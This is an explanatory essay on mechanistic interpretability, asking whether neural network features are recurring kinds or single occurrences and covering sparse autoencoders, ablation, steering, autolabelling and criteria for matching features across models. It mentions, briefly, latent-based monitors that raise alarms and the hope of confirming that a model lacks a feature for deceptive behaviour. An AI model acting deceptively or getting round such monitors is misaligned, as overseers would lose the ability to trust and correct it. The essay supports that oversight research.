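# Features of neural networks as recurring kinds or as single occurrences

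## What a feature, a kind and an occurrence are

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. They usually describe it in terms of features. A feature is a structure in the network's internal activity, most often a direction, that responds to some property of the input and that later computation may use. Researchers have reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for Arabic script and for phrases like "would have". They use the word "feature" both for a part of one network, as a particular valve is part of one engine, and for a kind of thing that many networks have, as many engines have a valve of the same design. These two uses lead to different counts of the same findings.

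Suppose a team studies two language models, A and B, and trains three dictionaries for each. A dictionary is a long list of directions that a learning algorithm extracts from a model's activity. The team trains each model's three dictionaries in the same way except for the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Each of the six dictionaries has an entry, or latent, labeled "coffee". How many features has the team found?

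Six is a defensible answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word "feature" is loose enough to cover a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry or a part of a circuit. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) explicitly use it for a dictionary entry, so each latent counts separately. Two is also defensible, because the three dictionaries for model A are attempts to describe the same object. If they agree, the team has found one thing in A three times, and one thing in B. Someone who wants to know what language models in general learn would count one coffee feature, which both models have.

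The answer "two" is correct only if the three latents for a model pick out the same part of it. The answer "one" also requires A's part and B's part to be alike in whatever way matters. A shared label doesn't show that either condition holds. In Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, Ronge and his co-authors found three latents in three different layers, all labelled "references to coffee". The three responded differently to the same text about coffee and had different effects on what the model wrote.

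### From neurons to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A neuron is one position in the list, at least in layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. A direction fixes the proportions between the entries, and a neuron is the special case in which only one entry is nonzero.

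Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one property, which makes a network harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

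Cosine similarity measures the overlap. It is the dot product of two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the products) divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction therefore gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Elhage et al. call this interference. It does little harm while few features are active at once. Large spaces also have room for many features with little interference, because although a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of nearly perpendicular directions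 grows exponentially with *n*.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

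On either account researchers need a method that looks for directions instead of neurons. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the common choice. It is a small model that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its decoder builds the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, with length one, and $b$ is a constant vector. The coefficient $f_i(x)$ is the latent's activation. The encoder computes it:

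$$f_i(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + \beta_i\bigr)$$

The vector $w_i$ and the number $\beta_i$ are learned too, and the maximum with zero switches off every latent whose sum comes out negative. Training adjusts all these quantities so as to minimise, on average over a great many activation vectors,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on any one token. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Directions have length one because training could otherwise shrink the coefficients and stretch the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity. Bricken's team started from a layer of 512 neurons and 8 billion activation vectors. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, and their largest had 131,072.

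As a toy example, let activations have two entries, and let the dictionary have three latents, "coffee", "tennis" and "law", with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Set each $w_i$ equal to $d_i$ and all the constants to zero. Suppose the network produces $x$ = (2, 0.2) on the token "espresso". The encoder's three sums are 2, −0.83 and −1.17, so only "coffee" is active, with coefficient 2. The reconstruction is (2, 0), which is close to $x$ even though the three latents share two dimensions. The squared error is 0.04, and with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.2, for a total of 0.24.

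If the coffee and tennis directions are both present at strength 1 on a token, then $x$ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder returns 0.5 for each instead of 1, because the two directions partly cancel each other. The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together.

In a real dictionary, $w_i$ and $d_i$ usually differ: $w_i$ determines when the latent is active, and $d_i$ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Two latents from different dictionaries can therefore add exactly the same direction to the reconstruction and still be active on different tokens, as Li (2026) points out in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

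### Removing a direction and adding it

To ablate a latent, the experimenter subtracts its contribution, $f_i(x)\,d_i$, from the activations at every token of one layer, runs the later layers on the result, and compares the output with the unedited one. On the "espresso" token above, ablating "coffee" turns (2, 0.2) into (0, 0.2) and leaves the part that the dictionary failed to reconstruct unchanged.

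Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, so unlike ablation it requires choosing a strength. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 with latent 9463 of a layer-18 dictionary, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unedited model wrote about margaritas and mojitos. With a steering coefficient of 2, it wrote about usually drinking coffee black. Such a result concerns one direction in one layer of one network.

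### Types, tokens and occurrences

The counting problem also arises with words. Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" has three words if repeats are ignored and ten if they are counted. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce called words in the first sense types and words in the second sense tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* explains that a type is a general sort of thing and its tokens are the concrete instances, in this case ten patches of ink or pixels.

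The single coffee feature that A and B share is a type in Peirce's sense, and the corresponding parts of A and B are its tokens. But "token" already means a piece of text in work on language models and a patch of an image in work on vision. Here, "occurrence" therefore means a feature as a particular part of one trained network, and "kind" means a feature as something that can recur in several networks.

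Logicians use "occurrence" differently, to mean a thing together with its place in a larger structure. Stein's line is itself a type, of which many printed copies exist. As a type it has no ink and so contains no word tokens, but the word "rose" still has four occurrences in it. Similarly, the number one has two occurrences in the sequence ⟨0, 1, 0, 1⟩, although there is only one such number. If model A's coffee feature is active on four tokens of a paragraph, a logician could speak of four occurrences in that paragraph. In the sense used here, there is one occurrence, the feature in model A, and four activation events.

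The two senses overlap in one case. A company may run the same trained weights on thousands of machines, but the copies count as one network, and nobody would count each copy as a new discovery. In this respect, a trained network is more like Stein's line than like a page with the line printed on it.

A kind differs from the set of its members. A set with one member fewer is a different set, but the human species would be the same species if one particular person had never lived. Likewise, if the team trains a model C next month and finds a coffee feature there, the list of known cases will grow but the kind will not change. On some accounts, a kind can also have badly formed examples, so a coffee feature with a few odd responses might still be a coffee feature.

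### Four levels

A sentence such as "we found a coffee feature" can refer to any of four things.

| Level | In the coffee example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Activation event | "Coffee" is active on the token "espresso" in one sentence | As many as the texts supply |
| Latent in one dictionary | One entry of one of model A's dictionaries | Six |
| Feature of one network (an occurrence) | The part of model A that responds to coffee | Two, if each model's dictionaries agree |
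| Kind across networks | The coffee feature, in whichever networks have it | One, if A's and B's features are alike |

Each step up the table is a separate inference and can fail while the others hold. The step from events to a latent can fail because the dictionary guarantees only that the events belong to the same entry, not that they have in common what the label describes. A second language model usually writes the label after reading a sample of texts on which the latent is active. One of the three "references to coffee" latents in Llama 3.1, in layer 29, turned out to be active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge's team suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin".

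*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a feature as involving a correspondence between something inside the model and some outside condition, and says the model exploits this correspondence to do a task. A latent only has to help reconstruct activations, which is a much weaker requirement. The autoencoder's training takes no account of what later layers do with the direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a latent may work well in a classifier without revealing the computation that the original model performs. Researchers who expect an ablation to carry over from one dictionary to another assume, as Li puts it, that the feature belongs to the network and not to one training run of the autoencoder. That is a substantial assumption, since Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents return when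 only the dictionary's seed changes. Bricken's team declined to say whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

They were less reserved about the last step. They compared dictionaries from two language models trained from different seeds, found close counterparts for many latents, and took this as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. They conceded that this was the weakest form of universality one could hope for, because the two models had the same design and training data. Ronge and his co-authors assumed the last step. They wanted to scrutinise the features of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet but had no access to its internals, so they tested Llama 3.1 and treated the results as indicative.

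"Particular" and "repeatable" are relative terms. Model A's coffee feature is particular relative to the kind, but repeatable relative to its own activation events. These two levels are easy to confuse. The layer-18 coffee latent in Llama 3.1 responded to English, German and Japanese text, so it generalizes over inputs, but even a thousand activation events across those languages would be evidence about only one model.

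### What depends on the choice

Someone who works with one model and one dictionary may never need the upper levels. For example, a monitor is a program that reads one latent's activation and raises an alarm above some threshold. For the monitor to work on model A, the latent must respond reliably in A, but it doesn't matter whether model B has anything similar or whether another dictionary would include the latent.

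This changes when a company replaces A with B. The label "coffee" is easy to copy, but the entry number from A's dictionary doesn't identify the same feature in B's. An exception is a dictionary that several models share by design, as in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), where entry 19604 responds to cardinal numbers in each of the models shown. To reuse the monitor, engineers need a direction in B that is active on the same inputs as the old one was in A. To reuse an edit, they also need removing that direction to change B's output in the same way that removing the old one changed A's. This second condition can fail even within a single network. Li paired latents from two dictionaries of the same layer of a vision model and found that removing a latent often changed the output differently from removing its partner.

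Counts of discoveries also depend on the level. In work that Ronge and his co-authors discuss, Anthropic's researchers found one "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of about a million entries, two in a dictionary of four million and eleven in one of 34 million, all for the same model. In the Llama 3.1 dictionaries, five latents in layer 18 have labels related to coffee, and more than 150 do across all 32 layers. These are counts of latents, and nobody has shown that Llama itself has over 150 coffee features.

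Researchers dispute whether a network has a definite number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends a theory that basic features, or atoms, exist, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with those most prevalent in the training data. The theory predicts that many latents of a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that this held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparison. If they are right, researchers could in principle merge the duplicate latents and count the features. If the same activations can be divided up in several equally good ways, the number of latents describes the dictionaries rather than the network. Until the coffee team has compared its latents, it should report six of them and leave out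 the "two".

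## Choosing what makes two features the same

Before the coffee team can compare its latents, it has to decide what counts as agreement. Suppose it picks one latent from each model. A's latent is active on mentions of coffee in English and German, and when the team ablates it, A stops writing words such as "espresso" and "brew". B's latent is active on the same texts, but B writes about coffee just as often when the team ablates its latent. Whether A and B share a feature depends on whether the team compares the property the latents respond to, the directions that carry them, their effects, their places in a longer computation, or their histories in training.

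### Content and vehicle

Philosophers of mind distinguish the content of a representation from its vehicle. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to neural networks, defining the content as the thing outside the network that is represented and the vehicle as the internal state that represents it. If a direction in A's activations represents coffee, then coffee is the content and the direction is the vehicle.

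Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. In a 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which places features inside the network. They also wrote that some neurons recognise dog-related features such as heads, which are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties of the input, but they also applied it to curve detectors, which are neurons.

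If "feature" means content, A and B share the coffee feature whenever both respond to coffee, just as two newspapers can share a topic. This report uses "feature" for the vehicle and "property" for the content. The distinction between vehicle and content is separate from the one between kinds and occurrences, because vehicles also come in kinds. For example, "a single neuron that responds to curves" describes a kind of vehicle that many vision models contain.

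The two coffee latents look the same if we compare their content, since they respond to the same texts. But activity alone doesn't determine what that content is. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", gives an example from the brain. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one. Their activity correlates with edges in the image, with boundaries between objects and with small elements of texture, and the correlations alone don't establish which of these the cells represent. Activity on coffee texts likewise correlates with coffee, with hot drinks and, in at least one latent, with the letters "coff".

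A theory of content is an account of what settles such cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* lists the candidates for what determines content: a vehicle's relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. The latents in A and B have the same content if inputs alone determine it, but not if effects on the output also matter, because B makes no visible use of its latent.

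Baker and colleagues sort uses of "representation" into three levels that bear on B's latent. At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or come in a form that later stages could use. At the third, the system must use the information. B's latent represents coffee at the first level, probably at the second, and not at the third. Baker and colleagues don't treat the later levels as more correct, because each level suits a different kind of research.

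The first level is awkward for sorting features into kinds because, under it, no activation counts as an error. If a latent represents whatever it correlates with, then a latent that is active on both "coffee" and "coffin" represents something broader than coffee. To call it a flawed coffee feature and count it with the other coffee features, the team needs a criterion that includes what the network uses the latent for.

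By vehicle, the comparison between A and B hardly gets started. If A has 4,096 activations per token and B has 3,072, the cosine between their coffee directions isn't even defined. Equal sizes don't help much. Elhage and colleagues point out that in some layers, such as word embeddings, one can apply an invertible linear transformation $M$ to the activations $x$ and undo it in the weights $W$ that read them:

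$$(W M^{-1})(M x) = W x$$

The altered network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but its directions are different. In two dimensions, suppose A's coffee direction is (1, 0) and $M$ is a quarter turn. The coffee direction in the altered copy is then (0, 1), and its cosine with the original is 0. The two directions respond to the same texts, have the same effects, occupy the same place in the computation and come from the same training run, so they differ only in vehicle.

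Raw direction is a poor criterion for matching features between networks, because you have to align the two networks' activation spaces before comparing directions. You can skip this step within one layer of one network, because two dictionaries of that layer describe the same activations in the same coordinates.

### Effect, place and origin

A causal criterion compares what happens when the experimenter removes or changes each feature. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, says that a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. A's latent meets both conditions and B's latent meets only the first. Freiesleben reviewed the evidence for single units that supposedly represent human concepts, and concluded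 that they often have only a weak association with the concept and don't share its functional role, so the second condition excludes many of them.

Two answers from a language model can have similar meanings but different mechanisms, or the reverse. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from the language model Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer by its meaning and by how strongly the internal features active on the question pushed the model towards the answer's words. Some answers meant nearly the same but drew on different features, while others differed in meaning but drew on similar ones. Grouping the answers by either measure alone produced groups that were mixed on the other. The study compared whole answers from one model, so it is only an analogy for pairs of features, but it is a reason not to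 infer one kind of sameness from the other.

Two features can also have the same effect but belong to different circuits, the chains of components that together carry out a task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) constructed an example using networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguish them.

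Sun and Toneva compared the networks' insides without needing to describe the algorithms. They counted two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they made a variant of one network by altering parts that play no role in the task, then checked whether the variant's activations resembled the original's more closely than a second network's did. The score is near 1 if the second network is as close as the variant about half the time, and 0 if the variant is always closer. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. Algorithms could therefore be more or less similar, with two sorting procedures more alike than a sorting and a counting procedure.

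They then turned to trained language models and sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the GPT-2 family does this with one circuit and the Pythia family with another, a difference that can't be seen by comparing only the completed sentences. Sun and Toneva's scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models came out closer to GPT-2 than expected, for reasons that remain unclear.

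The circuit criterion also has a difficulty, because whether two features have the same place in the circuit depends on which description of the circuit the researcher has adopted. Sun and Toneva cite work showing that one algorithm can fit several circuits and that one circuit can fit several algorithms.

The remaining criterion is origin, which can mean two things. First, one feature may descend from another. If a company trains a copy of A further on medical notes, the copy inherits A's coffee direction. That direction might drift until it responds mainly to caffeine poisoning, and the two features would then have the same origin but different contents. Second, two features with no common ancestor may arise at the same stage of training or in response to the same pressure. The coffee features of A and B could share an origin only in this second sense, because the two models come from separate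 training runs.

### Three definitions and a circle

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature, each of which implies a criterion for when two features are the same. The first defines a feature as any function of the input. Two features are then the same only if they give the same value on every input, so a difference on one token would make A's coffee feature different from B's. The definition is also too broad, because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature along with "cat" and "car", even though only the latter two seem to be features and "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of them.

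On the second definition, features are properties that people can understand, so two features are the same if they match the same human concept. Elhage and colleagues objected that a network may rely on a property nobody has thought of. AlphaFold, the protein-folding program, might have found a chemical structure that matters for folding and has no name yet.

"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with the third definition in mind, though it warns against settling on any definition too early. Under this definition, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they keep appearing in vision models above some size. Two neurons in different networks are instances of the same feature if they are dedicated to the same property. Recurrence is part of the definition, because "reliably" refers to what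 happens across many networks. The definition applies first to kinds, and a particular neuron counts only as an instance of one.

Elhage and colleagues admit that this is "slightly circular". The suspicion is that "sufficiently large" means no more than "large enough to have a neuron for the feature". A footnote to their paper gives a more careful version, which one can write as follows:

$$p \text{ is a feature} \iff \text{there is a size } N \text{ such that networks of size } n \ge N \text{ reliably dedicate a neuron to } p$$

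The right-hand side mentions only sizes, neurons and the property $p$, so the formula is not viciously circular. But it doesn't generate the candidates: a researcher has to think of "coffee", "coffee in a café" or "coffee or tea" before looking for the neuron. No finite search can rule a candidate out, because if ten networks have no neuron for coffee, a larger one still might. The formula also omits the training data, and a network trained only on chess games will never have a coffee neuron, however large it is.

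The omission matters most for a feature found in only one network. Suppose A's training data include an internal product code that appears nowhere else, and A has a direction that detects the code and relies on it to answer customers. If the definition ranges over language models in general, this direction isn't a feature, even though ablating it would ruin A's answers. If the definition ranges over networks trained on A's data, it may well be one. If nobody has examined a second network, claiming to have found a feature is partly a prediction about networks that may not exist yet. According to the footnote, the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which is the much more common case.

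Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition doesn't mention other networks. The product-code direction meets it, but B's coffee latent doesn't, because it predicts coffee without having any visible effect. They add that existing methods only approximate features, and that a model may encode a concept such as refusal in a complex way across several layers.

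This definition is the better one to start from for someone with only one network, because one network is enough to test it. It leaves open whether model A's feature and another model's feature are of the same kind. Both could predict coffee and be causally relevant to it, and still differ in what they do.

### Whether there is a list to discover

These definitions reflect a disagreement about whether features exist in the way that chemical elements do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be divided into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes Olah and colleagues, who imagine a periodic table of visual features that researchers would find in model after model.

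Chemical elements are a standard example of natural kinds, which Freiesleben describes as concepts that exist in the world independently of human goals and lend themselves to scientific inference. A chemist who knows that a sample is copper can infer a great deal about its behaviour. If "coffee feature" were a natural kind, someone who found one in a new model could infer its likely effects and neighbours without testing each one.

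Recurrence is the natural evidence for such kinds. If networks with different designs learn the same features, their designs can't explain the match. But these networks may still share most of their training text, so the recurring features could reflect the habits of people who write online rather than divisions in the world. The kinds also don't have to match human concepts. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, including texture patterns that help classify images but that people don't use.

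The strong feature hypothesis is a much more ambitious claim. It starts from the idea that networks represent many properties as directions, for which researchers have considerable evidence. It adds that networks represent everything they compute with as directions, and that each direction has a single meaning, which one can state without describing the rest of the network. If so, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the network completely. This would be useful for safety because someone could check the full list to confirm, in an example from Elhage and colleagues, that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour.

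The evidence for the first step doesn't support the others. A network might have a counter for how many times the network has repeated some internal operation. The counter would have a precise function but wouldn't correspond to any property of the input, so a label based on the texts where it is active would miss what it does. The content criterion also fails, because two such counters don't represent any property that could be compared, and only their roles can make them the same.

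A direction's meaning can also depend on context. The same direction may mark plural nouns in the circuit that chooses a verb form, but appear to represent something narrower in the texts where it is most active. Some knowledge may have no direction of its own. For example, a chess program can choose one move over another because of a long search through possible replies, without any internal state that represents the reason.

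Such cases favour a second view, on which features are the working parts of one network. Philosophers of science use "mechanism" for a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that interpretability researchers seek explanations of this type. Something is part of a mechanism because of what it contributes, and it would contribute as much if no other network had anything like it. On this view, the causal and circuit criteria come first, and finding that a feature recurs in other networks is a further discovery.

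It is hard to know when one has found a network's real parts. Researchers often define features as the basic variables of the algorithm that the network runs, but their usual examples, such as directions for a language or a landmark, are only salient properties of the input that they can locate and manipulate. The well-established examples of basic variables come mainly from toy networks. Even for a small network that does modular addition, researchers revised their account of one layer more than once.

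A third position is to stop looking for a privileged list of features. Suppose a network is given pictures that each show one shape in one colour, with three possible shapes and three possible colours, and it represents each shape and each colour by its own direction. All six directions are at right angles, and each is present at strength 1 when its shape or colour appears. A dictionary with six latents can reconstruct every activation vector perfectly, with two latents active per picture. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "red circle", can also do this, with one latent active per picture. If the researcher has only 50 pictures, a dictionary with one latent per picture is a third possibility.

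The autoencoder's training favours the nine combinations over the six colour and shape latents, even though in this example the network itself handles colour and shape separately. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the penalty on activity differs. With a colour latent and a shape latent each active at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2, so a single "red circle" latent needs a coefficient of only about 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ.

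The two dictionaries lead to different expectations about pictures outside the training set, although someone who thinks all decompositions are equally good could point out that both fit the activations exactly. If the researcher left out blue triangles, a dictionary of the remaining eight combinations would have no latent for them, whereas the six colour and shape latents would already cover them. In this example, the shorter list is closer to how the network works. A tester who wants to check the network's behaviour case by case may still prefer the longer list of nine combinations.

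Researchers' writings don't show which view prevails. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) coded five influential papers and found that three treat the structures in networks as products of design and training, while none treats them as independently real. But one person did all the coding, and the five papers concern interpretability and machine learning broadly, not features inside language models.

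*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends pluralism and argues against the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain an animal by its organs, its cells or its molecules, and no level is the only mechanistic one. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by ion channels. This pluralism does not accept just any decomposition. Decompositions should be judged by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which depends on what the researcher is trying to do. On this view, a small dictionary with one San Francisco latent and a large one with eleven need not contradict each other.

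A defender of basic units could reply that pluralists still have to explain why many latents of a small dictionary reappear in larger ones, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found.

Pluralism also carries the practical risk that a researcher who may use any of five criteria for sameness can look at a pair of features first and choose the criterion afterwards. If unrelated features pass each test 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that an unrelated pair passes at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The researcher can base the criterion on the research question only by fixing both before making the comparison.

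### One case or a generalisation

Trott, a cognitive scientist, starts from the researcher's aim. Idiographic research describes an individual case, and nomothetic research looks for general statements about a population. An accurate map of the coffee circuit in A completes an idiographic project, but it is only a sample of one for a researcher who wants to say how language models in general handle coffee.

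Trott thinks interpretability is mostly nomothetic, meaning that it aims to find general laws, but notes that it lacks a clear population to generalise about. He characterises a trained model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, any of which might affect what it learns. The models researchers can download are not a representative sample of the possible ones, because commercial and research interests determine which models exist. Trott argues that generalisations would still be needed if automated tools could map every new model from scratch, because researchers would need a vocabulary for how the maps agree and differ.

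Trott proposes five axes along which components of different networks may correspond. He models them on neurophysiology, where researchers group cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections even though individual brains vary. He illustrates the axes with attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, but intends the axes to apply to any component. The table applies them to invented claims about coffee features.

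| Axis | What the networks have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job | In each model, removing one direction stops the model from writing about coffee |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which the component appears | The direction appears in each model after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, by number or as a share of the depth | The direction lies about halfway through each model |
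| Relational | Connections to other components | In each model, the direction feeds a direction for drinks in the next layer |
| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | The directions for coffee, tea and cocoa form the same triangle in each model |

Induction heads match across models on most axes of this scheme. An induction head finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, so after "Ada Lovelace" a second "Ada" leads to "Lovelace". Trott reports that these heads exist in models of various sizes, form along similar trajectories in training, work with a head that attends to the previous token, and tend to sit at similar relative depths. These similarities cover every axis except the configurational one. Correspondence can also be partial. In Trott's own measurements of a simpler type of head, the time at which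 the heads formed varied less across networks than their location.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. He compares this to evolutionary biology, where different systems often reach the same goal by different means. Agreement on other axes makes the claim more convincing, and disagreement can be informative if it corresponds to some other difference between the models.

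Content has no separate axis, so "function" needs care when applied to a latent. Trott warns that a head's attention pattern is not enough to establish its function, because the pattern doesn't show what the head contributes to the model's predictions. Likewise, the texts on which a latent is active are not enough to establish the latent's function. The coffee latents in A and B are active on the same texts, but ablating them has different effects. The team can therefore report that both models have a direction that responds to coffee, but not that the two directions have the same function.

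## Establishing a feature within one network

Even showing that model A has a direction that responds to coffee takes several steps. Researchers who have trained a dictionary usually begin by running a lot of text through the network and collecting the passages on which one latent is most active. These passages show what activates the latent most strongly, but not what it does at weaker activations. Ronge and colleagues found that a layer-15 latent in Llama 3.1, labelled as references to climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so the label can't describe most of its activity.

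A language model then writes the label. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 of the passages that activated the latent most strongly and describe what they share. At this point the label is only a guess about the latent.

The third step tests the guessed label on other text. Korznikov's team gave a separate GPT-4o-mini the label and 100 passages, 50 on which the latent was active at varying strengths and 50 random ones on which it was inactive. The model had to sort the passages into these two groups using only the label, and its accuracy became the label's score. Random sorting would score about 0.5. A high score shows that the label predicts when this latent is active, at least on passages like those in the test.

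An inaccurate label can score well when the comparison passages are random. Suppose a latent is active on every word containing "coff", and its label is "references to coffee". If 48 of the 50 active passages mention coffee, two mention coffins, and none of the 50 random passages mentions coffee, a careful judge using the label to predict where the latent is active gets 98 out of 100 right. A label that is too broad, such as "hot drinks", could also do well, because random text seldom mentions tea. Ronge's team partly avoided this problem by writing test sentences in four grades of relevance to coffee, from vacuum energy in physics, through bistros and macchiatos, to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse. The activation of their layer-18 coffee latent rose with each grade.

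Even a perfect label score concerns only the input. Bricken and colleagues also wanted a latent's effects on later layers to fit its label. Autoencoder training does not use those effects, so they can serve as a separate check. Ablation shows whether the network's output on the tested prompts depends on the latent's contribution.

Steering shows whether strengthening the latent changes the output in the expected way. In Ronge's procedure, a coefficient of −1 removes the latent's contribution and −2 reverses its sign. Given a sentence about a part of a Swedish breakfast that grows mainly in Brazil, the unedited model continued with "100% Arabica coffee". With the coffee latent at −2, it wrote "100% natural" and then mentioned vitamins.

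A steering result has to include the steering strength. Steering with a tennis latent at coefficient 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the model mentioned tennis only at coefficient 2. Steering tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and have little effect in late layers.

All these steps concern only one entry in one dictionary of model A. They do not show whether the entry would reappear if the team retrained the dictionary from another seed, or whether removing its counterpart elsewhere would have the same effect.

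### The same label on different latents

Each layer has its own dictionary of roughly 32,000 latents from a separate training run, and nothing in the training makes an entry in one dictionary correspond to an entry in another. It is still tempting to compare latents across layers by their labels, because labels are easy to search. Among the more than 150 coffee latents of Llama 3.1, the three labelled exactly "references to coffee" are in layers 6, 19 and 29. Someone who read only the labels could report that the coffee feature persists through most of the network, but the layer-29 latent responds to "coff".

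Labels are also unreliable within a single dictionary. For each of the five coffee-related latents in layer 18, Ronge and his co-authors chose ten terms that closely fitted its label, such as "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the latent labelled as references to cafés and coffee culture. If the labels captured the differences between the latents, each latent should have been the most active of the five on its own terms. Only two were. The latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" scored 0.48 on its own terms, while another coffee latent scored 3.38 on them. In further tests, the drinks latent did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself, but it did activate after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison".

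So different labels are weak evidence of different features. The study looked for easily found failures and lacked the resources for a representative sample, so it doesn't give a general error rate for labels. Its results also don't always show whether a latent mixes several concepts or just has a bad label.

### What a larger dictionary does to a latent

Even with perfect labels, the coffee team would have to choose how many latents the dictionary should have, and that choice affects what the latents are. Bricken's team found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents took its place, an effect called feature splitting. One was for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

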